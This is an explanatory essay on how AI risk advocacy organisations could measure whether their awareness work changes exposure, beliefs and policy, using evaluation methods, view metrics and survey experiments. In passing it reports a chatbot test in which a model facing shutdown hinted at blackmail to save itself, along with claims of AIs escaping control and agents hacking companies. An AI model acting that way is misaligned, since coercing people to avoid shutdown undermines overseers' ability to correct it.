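# How AI risk advocacy organisations could test whether awareness work changes outcomes

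## What awareness work is supposed to achieve, and how evaluators describe it

AI risk advocacy organisations try to persuade the public, lawmakers or companies that advanced artificial intelligence could do severe harm, even cause human extinction, and that someone should act before it does. Many focus on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at practically everything. Some want to halt its development and others want to regulate it. Awareness work is what these organisations do to make the public or decision-makers know of and care about the risk. It includes videos, advertisements, newspaper articles, polls, petitions, marches and meetings with members of parliament.

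Awareness work aimed at the general public is fairly new. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) reports that for about a decade, wealthy technology donors put hundreds of millions of dollars into persuading elite institutions that the risk from AI was serious. By spring 2026, several groups were paying or training online creators to reach everybody else. The Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, had funded 30 such projects. Andrea Miotti, founder of the British nonprofit ControlAI, described a "massive awareness gap with the public".

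Mass-media awareness work now includes cinema. In November 2026 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, launched a short film with the creative agency Don't Panic. MIRI planned cinema showings and outdoor advertising in New York, according to *rcc's Shortform* (rcc, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The campaign's website, *Do not accept*, presents its case as terms and conditions that AI companies have signed the reader up for, including "You accept that our AIs are already escaping our control."

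Other groups mobilise citizens. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* asked Americans to walk out on 20 October 2026, with partners including National Nurses United and the climate group Sunrise Movement. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reported a rally that day outside OpenAI's headquarters, part of a nationwide protest calling for a freeze on rapid AI development and action by Congress. ControlAI puts much of its effort into meeting legislators privately. In the retrospective *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!* (2026), Ishual, who leads ControlAI's work in Canada, counted over 135 Canadian lawmakers briefed for at least half an hour each since July 2025.

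### Six links from message to lower risk

A theory of change is the stated chain of causes by which an activity is supposed to produce its final result. In ControlAI's published theory, as Andrea (2026) set it out, deep awareness among decision-makers and the public makes countries willing to accept real sacrifices. Informed governments with public backing then ban the development of superintelligence at home and agree internationally to prevent it, on the model of nuclear non-proliferation. Ekō's petition *Stop the Race to Replace Humans* has a shorter one, in which signatures give "brave lawmakers a political mandate" to pass protective laws. Wilson argued in an Effective Altruism Forum post that companies will not slow down voluntarily, so only a movement large enough to force governments to intervene can gain time for safety research.

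The three versions differ in whom they try to reach and what they ask for, but each follows some stretch of the same six-link chain.

1. Message to exposure. The organisation puts something out, and the people it is meant for actually meet it. A brilliant film that only existing supporters watch has failed here.
2. Exposure to belief and concern. People who meet the message come away thinking the risk likelier or graver than they did, or worrying about it more.
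3. Concern to priority and action. The worry weighs enough against jobs, rent and everything else that people vote on it, write to a representative, give money or march.
4. Public pressure or a briefing to a lawmaker's conduct. A lawmaker who hears from constituents, or from an advocate across a table, does something she would not otherwise have done, such as asking a question, signing a statement or sponsoring a bill.
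5. Lawmakers' conduct to a law or company decision. Enough lawmakers act, or the right ones, that a legislature passes a law or a company changes course.
6. Law or decision to lower risk. The rule, once in force, makes the catastrophe less likely. A law that companies can evade, or one that governs the wrong thing, breaks the chain at its last step.

Professional campaign evaluators draw similar chains. In *Evaluating advocacy*, a working paper for the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, Naeve, Fischer-Mackey and colleagues (2017) sketched one for campaigns to improve public services and listed its assumptions. Messages have to reach their audience (link 1). People have to care about the problem, and other organisations have to be willing to spend time and money on it (roughly links 2 and 3). Political leaders have to listen to the public and be in some way accountable to it (link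 4), and the policy itself has to work (link 6). The list has no separate assumption for link 5, which is a serious omission for AI because a few dozen sympathetic legislators are still far from passing a law.

Because each link depends on the one before, weaknesses multiply. Suppose each of the six links has a 70 per cent chance of holding once the earlier ones have held. The whole chain then has about a 12 per cent chance of holding (0.7⁶). If five links instead hold 90 per cent of the time and one holds 5 per cent of the time, the chain succeeds about 3 per cent of the time. Making one of the strong links perfect barely changes that figure, while raising the weak one from 5 to 10 per cent doubles it. It therefore matters which link is weak, and Naeve and colleagues recommend rigorous impact evaluation where a theory of change has a critical bottleneck that is poorly understood from past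 evidence. This arithmetic simplifies real campaigns, where links hold by degrees and later links can affect earlier ones, as when news of a new bill feeds back into public concern.

A lawmaker briefing enters this chain at link 4, so it doesn't depend on voters seeing a video, believing it or acting on it. Under the 70 per cent assumption, the three remaining links all hold about a third of the time. Briefings are not necessarily the better choice, though, because a meeting reaches only one office, and a lawmaker persuaded in private may do little without voters behind her. ControlAI both briefs lawmakers and gives constituents tools for writing to their representatives. When a lawmaker it has briefed later supports its campaign, the cause may be the meeting, the letters or both.

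### The evaluator's vocabulary, on one example

In a hypothetical example, a group wants legislators to sign a public statement on AI risk. Eighty legislators agree to a meeting, but the staff have time for only 40 before the summer, so they choose 40 at random and schedule the rest for autumn. Nobody had signed at the start. By the end of the summer, 12 of the 40 briefed legislators have signed, and so have 5 of the 40 still waiting.

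An output is what an organisation produces, here the group's forty briefings. An outcome is what changes in people or institutions as a result, here the signatures that the briefings brought about. Impact is the final change in risk, which nobody will observe by autumn, if ever.

The number of signatures the briefings caused depends on the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the activity. Five of the legislators still waiting for a briefing signed, so the best guess is that about five of the twelve briefed legislators who signed would have done so anyway. Attribution is the estimate of how much of a change an activity caused, which here is about seven signatures. This estimate is rough, because even if the briefings had done nothing, chance in the draw would still have split the seventeen signatures at least this unevenly about one time in ten.

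Contribution is a looser notion. An activity contributes to an outcome if it was a necessary or helpful part of the cause. One legislator may have signed because the briefing came a week after a worried letter from a constituent, when neither would have been enough alone. Both contributed, and there is no sensible way to divide the credit for her signature between them. Naeve and colleagues found that advocacy organisations often aim to show contribution because many groups usually push for the same policy at once. They add that evaluators can still measure what a coalition achieved together, even when nobody can divide the credit among its members.

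### Why draw names from a hat

Each legislator in the example has two possible summers, one with a briefing and one without, and an observer only ever sees one of them. The effect of the briefing on her is the difference between the two, so nobody can measure it for a single person. For groups there is a way round. The gap in signing rates between the briefed and the unbriefed has two parts:

observed gap = average effect of the briefing + the gap that would have existed with no briefings at all

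Random assignment makes the last term zero on average, because a draw from a hat is unrelated to party, curiosity, ambition, constituents' views or anything else that inclines a legislator to sign, including traits nobody recorded. The forty who wait therefore indicate what the briefed forty would have done without a briefing. If the staff had instead briefed whoever answered their emails first, the last term would probably be positive, because legislators keen to meet the group are also more likely to sign its statement.

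Comparing the same people before and after has a different leftover term:

change over time = average effect of the briefing + whatever would have changed anyway

In the example, that method attributes all twelve signatures to the briefings. With AI, the second term can be very large. Only two people attended the first protest held in 2023 by Pause AI UK, which wants governments to stop companies developing the next generation of AI. Foot (2026) reported in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* that tens of thousands signed up within days in September 2026. By November, hundreds marched with the group to Downing Street, according to Anadolu Agency's *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*. The group's demand had stayed the same, but the news had changed and was full of AI agents hacking companies and warnings that humanity had a one-in-ten chance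 of dying out before the decade ended. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described how people outside the labs increasingly took such numbers as a safety alarm rather than a thought experiment. Pause AI may well have contributed, if only because alarmed people had somewhere to go, but its membership curve cannot show how much.

Opponents who blame the movement for the whole rise in public concern make the same mistake as organisations that claim the whole rise as their own achievement. For example, Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, believed a billion-dollar network of funders had manufactured public distrust of AI.

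Random assignment also has limits. If a briefed legislator persuades a colleague still waiting for a briefing to sign, the comparison understates the effect. Random assignment also needs many units, such as people, towns or legislators' offices, and a national law is a single event. It therefore suits links 1 to 4 but can rarely be used for links 5 and 6, where evaluators mostly have to test rival explanations of a single case against the evidence. Naeve and colleagues reviewed 56 impact evaluations of advocacy, all of them about attempts to change the behaviour of individuals or groups, and found none of policy advocacy.

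### The case for testing, and the doubt that public opinion matters

Testing helps advocacy groups decide how to spend limited money. A group that pays for a film has less money for briefings, and without some estimate of what each achieves, it can only choose between them by preference. Campaigners who expect superintelligence within a few years also need to test early, because they cannot wait a decade to evaluate a programme.

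The numbers that are easiest to collect also tend to overstate success. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, told an audience of creators about one that had flopped. It covered a test in which a chatbot facing shutdown hinted at blackmail to save itself. Spartz replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail buried in the research paper, and the video went on to reach 10 million views, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. That is a real gain at link 1, but a view count is only a proxy, a measurable stand-in for an outcome nobody can measure yet. A better title can multiply the views without making any viewer more concerned.

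Informed people's hunches conflict, so they are a poor substitute for testing. When MIRI's film appeared, rcc objected that it never defines superintelligence or explains why superintelligence would lead to extinction, so newcomers would learn only that extinction is bad. Caleb Biddulph replied that plenty of people already distrust AI companies and know the idea from *The Terminator*, and that many respond better when emotion comes before argument. Seth Herd thought any advertising was better than none. Someone could test these predictions about link 2 by showing the film to a random half of a few thousand strangers, showing the other half an unrelated advertisement, and asking everyone the same questions afterwards.

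MIRI has been wary of this kind of measurement. In its 2024 communications strategy, it wrote that the effectiveness of op-eds, podcasts and interviews is hard to measure, and that it was therefore trying all of them. In its 2025 fundraiser, it said it wanted to avoid "the trap of focusing only on clearly legible short chains". A book that changes what journalists regard as a respectable worry might matter more than a leaflet whose effect is easy to measure, and a funder who pays only for measured effects will fund the leaflet. This is a reason not to demand proof of everything, but some steps in a long chain are short enough to test, such as whether strangers understand a film.

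A more basic objection is that none of this reaches the people who decide. The Right Questions' *The Wrong Lever* (2026), a short podcast script, argues that a small set of White House officials, technology executives and regulators sets the pace of AI, and that they respond far more to competition with China, market incentives and bureaucratic infighting than to opinion polls. It concludes that advocates should work on those people's incentives, for instance by offering faster regulatory approval to companies with demonstrably safe practices. The script offers little evidence for this. It asserts that those in power often ignore polls, and it credits insiders' actions, such as the safety researcher Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024, with more influence than any social media campaign, without comparing the two. The view is still plausible, and if it is right, much awareness work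 is wasted.

This claim combines two others. The first, about link 4, is that voters' opinions and letters do not change what lawmakers do. The second, about link 5, is that ordinary lawmakers' actions do not change what governments and companies decide. Britain provided an example of the second in September 2026. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reported that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back Alex Sobel's proposed ban on superintelligence, and that the government called it the wrong approach. But this was one request in one country, and Foot reported that Burnham's deputy said that week that the government needed to "heed the warnings".

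An evaluator can look for evidence on each claim. If link 4 is broken, lawmakers' offices randomly chosen to receive constituents' letters, or a poll of their own voters, should behave the same as the offices not chosen. If link 5 is broken, the record of how a government or company reached its decision should show no sign that legislators' bills, hearings and letters affected it. The link 5 test is much weaker because such decisions are few and the records are partly secret. Neither claim concerns links 1 to 3, so an organisation that tests only its videos will learn nothing about whether the sceptics are right.

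## Measuring whether the message reaches anyone

More data is available on Link 1, from message to exposure, than on any other link because platforms collect so much of it automatically. Little of that data shows whether, or how often, the intended audience encountered the message.

An impression is one appearance of an advertisement or a video's thumbnail on a screen, whether or not anyone looks at it. A view is one playback. Watch time is the total number of minutes played. Recall is what people remember seeing when an interviewer asks them later. A group can do well on all four and still miss its audience. A million views may come from a million strangers or from 50,000 enthusiasts who watch everything on the subject. Even a million separate viewers don't help a campaign aimed at voters in Ohio if they live in Germany.

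YouTube's definition of a view also changes. It used to count a view of an ordinary video only after about 30 seconds, but since 24 August 2026 it has counted one as soon as playback starts, as McNeal (2026) reported in *Your YouTube views are about to go up, but there's a catch*. Gupta, in *Youtube overhauled the metric SMEs use to pick creators*, expected counts to jump on both old and new videos with no real change in how many people watched. In November, Press Publish's *YouTube Changed What Counts as Views (Again)* (2026) covered a further change, which apparently concerns people watching together. An organisation that compares its spring and autumn videos by views is now comparing different quantities. Engaged watch hours are a safer measure to track over time, because YouTube still bases creators' earnings on "engaged" viewing.

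### Hornik's case for counting exposure first

In *Public Health Communication* (2002), Robert Hornik, a communication researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, tried to explain why several large, carefully controlled community trials had found that health campaigns did little, while some national efforts with weaker evaluations seemed to have changed behaviour. He argued that the trials had often added little to people's existing exposure. National media covered the same subjects in the comparison towns, so residents of the treated towns met only slightly more messages than everyone else. On this account, many campaigns fail because too few people meet the message often enough for it to have a chance of persuading them.

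Hornik's own later work showed that exposure isn't enough. He led the evaluation of a US anti-drug advertising campaign that reached the great majority of young people, and found no sign that it reduced marijuana use. But without measuring exposure, an evaluator can't tell whether a campaign failed because its message was bad or because nobody saw it.

Hornik's comparison towns are relevant to AI campaigns because the news is already full of AI risk. A film's contribution is the extra exposure it provides, which may be small for people who follow the news and large for those who don't. Hornik's point about frequency also applies. Michaël Trazzi, who makes AI safety videos, said he came to understand *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, by hearing a podcast about it, reading it, watching two videos and then editing clips of interviews with one of its creators. *Rethinking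 The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (Trazzi, 2025) concludes that people need a great deal of repeated exposure to follow the arguments fully. That is one enthusiast's experience, but a view count doesn't measure how often each person has encountered the arguments.

### A price for attention

A group paying for exposure also needs to know what it costs. Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, proposed a common unit, the quality-adjusted viewer-minute, and ranked channels by how many of these each dollar bought:

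quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

The first three terms give the number of minutes people actually watched. Where creators supplied no data, Abramovitch assumed that people watched 33 per cent of each video. The other three terms are weights that Abramovitch chose by judgement.

- Qa is the quality of the audience. A person drawn at random from the world's population counts as 1, and someone with more influence or at a turning point in a career counts for more. An audience consisting only of the US president might score a billion.
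- Qf is fidelity, meaning how well an important message gets across. The reference is an average video by Robert Miles, one of the earliest AI safety YouTubers. If you would trade four minutes of some other video for one minute of Miles, the other video scores a quarter.
- Qm is how far the message matches what the person doing the scoring wants said. It runs from 1 down to −1, for the exact opposite.

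Costs include creators' unpaid time at a market rate, and income from advertising and sponsors counts against them.

Good AI safety channels produced about 150 to 300 quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar. Abramovitch and Chen compared this with the cost of buying attention directly. Promoting an existing video on YouTube costs about three cents for a 15-second view, or about 8 minutes per dollar. A 30-second Super Bowl advertisement that costs $8 million and reaches 120 million people also buys about 8 minutes per dollar, or 24 if viewers are given triple weight because most are American. Paying people the average world income to watch would buy 10 minutes per dollar.

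The channels look about twenty times better than advertising, partly because their figure of 150 to 300 is weighted for quality, while the advertising figures of 8 and 10 are not. Mox, an organisation offering a fellowship to AI safety video makers, put the unweighted figure for the field at about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar. That is still about fifteen times the figure for advertising, which leaves out the cost of making the advertisement. A good video gets more viewing per dollar because YouTube recommends it for free.

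Funders can't count on new spending to achieve the same scores. The scores are averages over money already spent, as Abramovitch and Chen acknowledge, but a funder wants to know what the next dollar will buy. The scores also cover only channels that survived, and a funder backing new creators would have to include those who gave up after six videos in the average.

### One channel under two sets of weights

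Trazzi disputed his score the day after the ranking appeared. Abramovitch had estimated the watch time of Trazzi's TikTok clips from their view counts, and by Trazzi's figures the estimate was about ten times too low. Abramovitch had also put the cost at $24,000, while Trazzi counted $8,000 for four weeks' work at $2,000 a week. Trazzi said that correcting both numbers raised the score of his short-form clips from 18 to 389. Abramovitch rejected the lower cost and put it at $26,000, because the clips went back thirteen weeks. He said unpaid weeks had to count at the same rate as paid ones, or creators could improve their scores by not paying themselves.

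Trazzi called the 18 and the 389 quality-adjusted, but he later commented that the 18 was plain viewer-minutes per dollar, so both figures appear to be unweighted. In the same comment, he put his total at 4.15 million minutes. Dividing that by Abramovitch's $26,000 gives 160 minutes per dollar, to which the quality weights can then be applied.

Abramovitch had given the clips a combined weight of 0.1. He thought that short videos draw a much less valuable audience, and that excerpts from other people's podcasts convey little:

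160 × 0.1 = 16

Trazzi went through his ten most popular clips and arrived at 3 for audience, 0.45 for fidelity and 0.75 for message:

160 × 3 × 0.45 × 0.75 ≈ 162

The same channel, with the same minutes and budget, can therefore score either far below the range for good channels or within it. The error in watch time was just as large, but Trazzi could resolve it by adding up his TikTok figures by hand, and there is no comparable check for the weights. A Berkeley student has proposed calibrating the measure with eight watch parties of ten viewers each, plus paid raters, for $14,800. That could improve the fidelity weight, but the value of an audience depends on what the organisation wants from it.

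Abramovitch gave Miles's viewers an audience weight of 12 and those of Rational Animations, an animation channel with more views, a 4. He had asked about 50 people, most of them at gatherings around San Francisco, which AI safety creators they watched, and every one of them named Miles first. Their answers are relevant to someone recruiting researchers, though Trazzi pointed out that Miles had been almost alone in the field for years. But they are close to irrelevant for a group that wants constituents to write to Congress. Such a group should give a high weight to voters in the districts it cares about and very little to anyone else, which would change the ranking.

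Paid promotion also complicates the raw numbers. Trazzi noted that some podcasts buy views, and suggested checking the ratio of likes to views. A podcast episode with 20,000 views and 50 likes has a ratio 20 to 40 times lower than he would expect for an unpromoted video. Abramovitch saw no problem, because the denominator already includes the cost of promotion. But the figures don't distinguish viewers who chose to watch from those who sat through an advertisement before something else.

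### Watching as consumption

Other commenters objected to viewer-minutes as the unit. One, lucia, wrote that the calculation measures how much video people watch rather than change in the world. Martin Percy, who makes interactive training films and so has an interest in the matter, said YouTube's data cannot show whether viewers understood anything or changed their beliefs. Another commenter compared counting viewer-minutes to counting the bed nets a charity hands out instead of the malaria cases it prevents.

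Abramovitch largely conceded this, replying that funders really want to buy thought, career changes, protests or letters to the government, and that minutes are an imperfect proxy for the engagement that leads to them. He still preferred minutes to views, arguing that hardly anyone acts on a one-minute clip, while people do act on long podcasts and books. Michael Dickens doubted that value grows in proportion to time watched, since a viewer's hundredth minute probably matters far less than the first. When Dickens ranked the same channels by views per dollar, Trazzi's TikTok clips came first with 217, six times the figure for the next channel. Abramovitch and Chen's finding that ordinary-length videos gave better value than short ones therefore depends on measuring minutes rather than views.

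Trazzi proposed multiplying views by the share of viewers who do what the video asks. His example was a video by a small channel, Siliconversations, about emailing representatives. It led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, a rate of at least 2.5 per cent. He believed that a collaboration between ControlAI and Rational Animations had produced many fewer emails from 1.4 million views. Counting emails measures link 3, but it is biased because it misses other effects, such as a viewer starting a three-year change of career. It is still a better measure than views for a group whose plan depends on constituents' letters.

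### What 80,000 Hours got for its money

Advertising can reach many people cheaply but miss the people an organisation most wants to reach. 80,000 Hours (2025), a nonprofit that gives career advice and now concentrates on AI, spent $4.8 million over two and a half years on social media advertisements and sponsoring YouTube creators. Its marketing reached hundreds of millions of people, and its newsletter list doubled between the end of 2022 and the end of 2024, to about 563,000. On average, results met or beat expectations. But when staff analysed the impact in the second quarter of 2025, they concluded that the advertisements weren't attracting especially promising users as cheaply as they wanted. The organisation cut its marketing budget from about $3 million a year to about $1 million and put more into making its own videos.

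Those videos appear on the channel AI in Context. In December 2025 the team published a retrospective on the first two, one about the *AI 2027* scenario and one about Elon Musk's chatbot Grok calling itself MechaHitler. The team had expected the first video to get 15,000 to 50,000 views.

| | *AI 2027* video | MechaHitler video |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
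| Average share watched | 29% | 35% |
| Cost, including staff time | about $160,000 | about $174,000 |
| Cost per hour watched | $0.11 | $0.39 |

An hour of video viewing cost only eleven cents, but the retrospective valued it at anywhere from a third to a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading the organisation's website. Compared with the website's readers, viewers are less likely to belong to the target audience and probably less engaged, though they are also less likely to have found the material some other way.

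That range is wide enough to change the verdict. If an hour of video is worth a third of an hour of reading, the *AI 2027* video delivered the equivalent of a reading hour for 33 cents. If it is worth 1/300, the figure is $33. In 2024, all of 80,000 Hours spent $10.38 million for 578,733 hours of engagement with its content, or about $18 an hour. The *AI 2027* video beats that average if an hour of it is worth more than about 1/160 of an average hour of engagement, and the second video does so only if an hour is worth more than about 1/46. Both thresholds fall inside the team's range. The comparison also favours video, because the $18 includes the cost of career advisers and a job board. The team judged that even at 1/300 the videos were towards the cheaper end of programmes the organisation considers worthwhile.

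More views would not narrow the range. The team wrote that it lacked good data on who was watching or whether the videos changed anyone's behaviour. When a commenter from an animal charity evaluator asked what the team was evaluating for, it replied that it had no end metric yet. It called this its biggest open question and hoped for clarity within a quarter or two.

The organisation's later accounts still rely on views. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update*, covering late 2025, described the second video by its three million views and a recommendation from the YouTuber Hank Green. A 2026 hiring notice from 80,000 Hours listed the two videos as having "10M+ views" and "3M+ views". *How AI in Context approaches thumbnails* describes making dozens of thumbnails per video and comparing them in tests of about six hours each. These quick, inexpensive tests help the team turn more impressions into views.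 Testing who is watching as routinely would be more useful to the team than finding another successful thumbnail.

### Asking the audience

In a recall survey, the organisation questions a random sample of its intended audience, such as adults in the districts it wants to reach. It first asks whether they have seen anything lately about dangers from AI, then shows them a still from its video and asks whether they recognise it.

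Some people will say yes to anything. They confuse one film with another, or want to be helpful. The remedy is to include a still from a fictitious campaign that never ran, made to look just as plausible. Suppose 18 per cent recognise the real film and 7 per cent "recognise" the invented one. If everyone who saw the real film remembers it, and everyone else claims to have seen it at the 7 per cent rate, then

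true exposure = (0.18 − 0.07) / (1 − 0.07) ≈ 12 per cent

Southwell, Barmada and colleagues (2002), in *Can We Measure Encoded Exposure?*, checked this kind of question against the US anti-drug campaign. Young people and parents were both much more likely to recognise advertisements that had aired than bogus ones. Recognition also correlated with the airtime the campaign had bought for each advertisement, at 0.82 among young people and 0.53 among parents. People's memories are evidently good enough to measure exposure to a large campaign.

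Recall surveys are harder to use for small campaigns. If each of the 8.9 million views of the *AI 2027* video had come from a different American adult, the video would have reached about 3 per cent of the country's adults. With a false-recall rate of 7 per cent, about a tenth of a national sample would claim to have seen it, and two-thirds of them would be wrong. Recall surveys therefore suit campaigns concentrated on a few towns or constituencies, where reach can be well above the false-recall rate. They also can't show by themselves whether the video changed anyone's beliefs, because people already worried about AI are more likely to watch and remember it.

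Audience panels don't depend on people remembering what they saw. A research company recruits people who resemble the population and logs what they watch, with their consent, so the organisation learns what share of its audience it reached and how many times. Advertisers multiply these two figures to get gross rating points, so 100 points can mean that everybody saw the message once or that a tenth of people saw it ten times. That difference matters if Hornik's argument is right, so an organisation should ask for both figures rather than the product. National panels have few members in any small area. One with 5,000 members has only about a dozen in an average US congressional district.

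For paid advertising, large platforms can withhold the advertisement from a random part of the audience, then ask both groups whether they remember it. Anyone in the withheld group who says yes is mistaken, so that group gives a false-recall rate for the real advertisement, which is better than a rate based on an invented campaign. Platforms can't do this for a video that spreads by recommendation, since nobody controls who sees it.

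## Testing whether exposure changes what people believe

To test link 2, from exposure to belief and concern, an evaluator has to separate a message's effect from the opinions viewers already held. Researchers have tried three designs on AI risk messages. In the weakest, which has produced the most impressive figures, they ask people whether a message changed their minds. In a stronger design, they ask the same question before and after the message. In the strongest, they show the message to a random group and compare that group with people who didn't see it.

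### Asking people whether they changed their minds

In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson reported a pilot study of 100 Americans. Twenty were friends and relatives, and Wilson hired the other 80 for $125.71 through Prolific, a website where people answer surveys for money. Each person read one of four short texts and answered questions, which took about three minutes in total. The texts covered experts' fears, the danger of an AI that takes its goals literally, an analogy in which an eight-year-old must hire someone to run a trillion-dollar company, and a story about people gradually losing control. Asked whether the reading had affected their concern about catastrophic risks from AI, 79 people reported more concern, 19 no change and 2 less concern. Wilson called it a definitive finding that short texts can influence concern.

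The answer options were skewed towards that result, with one way to be less concerned and three ways to be more concerned, so someone ticking boxes at random would report more concern three times in five. The question itself is a bigger problem, because when pollsters ask people how their opinion has changed, many answer with what their opinion is, as Graham and Coppock found in *Asking About Attitude Change* (2021). In 2017, for example, a polling firm asked 575 registered voters in Alabama whether allegations of sexual misconduct made them more or less likely to support Roy Moore, the Republican Senate candidate. Twenty-nine per cent chose "more likely". Graham and Coppock think these voters meant that they supported Moore anyway. Similarly, someone in Wilson's pilot who had feared AI for years could tick "much more concerned" to express that fear.

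Instead of asking people whether something made them more concerned, Graham and Coppock recommend asking how concerned they are now and how concerned they think they would be if they hadn't read it. They checked both formats against randomised experiments. According to *Errata On Graham and Coppock (2021)*, a later note of corrections, the direct question got the direction of the effect wrong in 12 of 20 comparisons, and the two-part version did so in 3. In SurveyMonkey's *How to ask about attitude change*, 39 per cent of people asked directly said a new coronavirus variant had made them more concerned about COVID, against 17 per cent with the two-part version. A lecturer who has only a feedback form should use the two-part version, though it still relies on people guessing correctly what they would otherwise have thought.

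Asking viewers which of two films is more convincing is also unreliable. People who rate a message as convincing tend to be the ones it persuades, but *Message Pretesting Using Perceived Persuasiveness Measures* (2019) argues that this correlation between individuals can't show which message persuades more. Viewers might all rate a gloomy film as unconvincing and still change their beliefs more than they would after a film they rated higher.

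One comparison in Wilson's pilot, between its four texts, was fair because the pilot assigned readers to texts at random and asked them all the same lopsided question. The loss-of-control story raised concern the most, scoring 1.88 on a scale from −1 to 3, and the text on literal goals raised it the least, scoring 1.24. But with only 25 readers per text, differences that large would turn up about 18 per cent of the time even if all four texts worked equally well.

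### Asking the same question before and after

A pre-post design measures the same people's opinions before and after a message, with no comparison group. This gives researchers a record of the earlier opinions, so they don't have to rely on people's memory of them.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that informs the public about such risks, used this design in December 2022 and again in April 2023. In the April round it showed seven news articles and videos to 50 Americans each. Depending on the item, people's average estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction rose by 4 to 11 percentage points, and their average concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The Observatory also asked people to name three events that could cause human extinction within a century. By this measure, awareness of AI rose in about 30 per cent of those who saw a Fox News item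 and 52 per cent of those who read The Economist. This measure is weak because someone who has just read about AI and extinction will probably name AI a few minutes later, whether or not the article was convincing.

When more time passes between the two measurements, the results of a pre-post design also reflect changes in the news, as Pause AI's membership curve did. The share of people who named AI before seeing any message rose from 6.9 per cent in December to 12.3 per cent in April, after heavy news coverage of ChatGPT.

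On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for 13 minutes and then had a longer conversation with the moderator, the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports two anonymous polls in which audience members estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or something similarly severe and permanent, if companies proceeded largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50 per cent before the event to 70 per cent after it.

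The rise in the median exaggerates the change. People chose among seven ranges, such as 40–60 and 60–80 per cent, so the median could move only from the middle of one range to the middle of another. A few people crossing 60 per cent were enough to raise it by twenty points. The mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Of the 89 people who answered both polls, 54 gave the same answer twice, 29 went up and 6 went down.

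Those 89 people were also unusual. They had chosen to spend an evening hearing about the book, and 93 per cent of them already agreed beforehand that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority. When a 2023 survey asked AI researchers a similar question about the likelihood of extinction, the median answer was 5 per cent. The change was largest among the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject. Nine of them raised their estimates and none lowered them, for an average rise of 12 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. The rise among the 15 may not extend to other people who know little about the topic, because these 15 had chosen to come.

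About 180 people attended and 129 answered the first poll, but Kestin and Soares could match only 89 of those 129 to an answer in the second. If the other 40 kept their original estimates, the average rise shrinks from 6.4 points to 4.4. To cancel the rise, they would have had to lower their estimates by an average of 14 points. That seems unlikely when only six people in the audience are known to have lowered theirs, so dropout probably doesn't explain the whole rise.

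Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, used a pre-post test inside a larger experiment. They had 97 people read a packet of articles about AI catastrophe, labelled "Doomsday". Afterwards, readers viewed AI's effect on society much more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing. The evidence was inconclusive on whether the packet changed the belief most advocates care about, that humans might lose control of AI. The packet may have failed to change this belief, or the test may not have been sensitive enough to detect a change, since Hou and colleagues used different statements about control before and after to avoid repetition. Four other groups read neutral explainers and answered the same two sets of statements, so comparing them with the Doomsday readers would have shown how much changing the statements affected the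 answers. Hou and colleagues compared the Doomsday readers only with their own earlier answers.

### Showing the message to a random group

Johanna, a master's student at Oxford, randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to four groups. Three groups each read a different article explaining that future AI could cause catastrophe, through misuse or by escaping control. One article focused only on the danger, one stressed promising efforts to reduce it, and one moved from fear to hope. The control group read none of them. Everyone then rated the level of risk from 1 to 7.

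The fearful article raised ratings of existential risk the most. Nine per cent of its readers gave the highest rating, against 2 per cent of the control group, and the share giving the lowest rating was a third of the control group's. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences between the three could easily be due to chance. The fearful article most increased support for a six-month pause on some AI development.

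Only Johanna's result, a rise from 2 to 9 per cent, can be credited to the message, because only hers comes with a randomly chosen control group. Wilson's figure of 79 per cent is much larger, but it measures something different.

Because participants were randomly assigned, the results show that the fearful article raised perceived risk more than the hopeful one, but not that fear was the reason. A commenter from the Existential Risk Observatory pointed out that each tone had only one article, so some other difference between the texts could be responsible. An organisation that wants to know which tone works needs to test several articles of each kind. Johanna also admitted to testing too many things without firm hypotheses. If a researcher makes 20 comparisons where there is no real effect, on average one will still be statistically significant at the usual threshold.

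### Polite answers, missing people and paid attention

A demand effect occurs when participants guess what a study is meant to find and answer accordingly. Kestin and Soares acknowledged that people who had just heard an hour of argument may have felt pressure to report a higher risk.

Demand effects seem to matter less than one might expect in ordinary online experiments. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, re-ran five political science experiments with more than 12,000 participants and found that telling a random selection of them what the researchers hoped to find barely changed the results. de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (a different Wilson), reviewed the evidence and concluded that good design is normally enough to deal with the problem. A less comforting explanation, which *Hey, participants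 in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) attributes to a researcher named Sood, is that people don't play along with the hypothesis because they are hardly reading. If so, careful readers might still play along. The evidence also comes from strangers online, so it has little bearing on a lecture audience or on Wilson's relatives.

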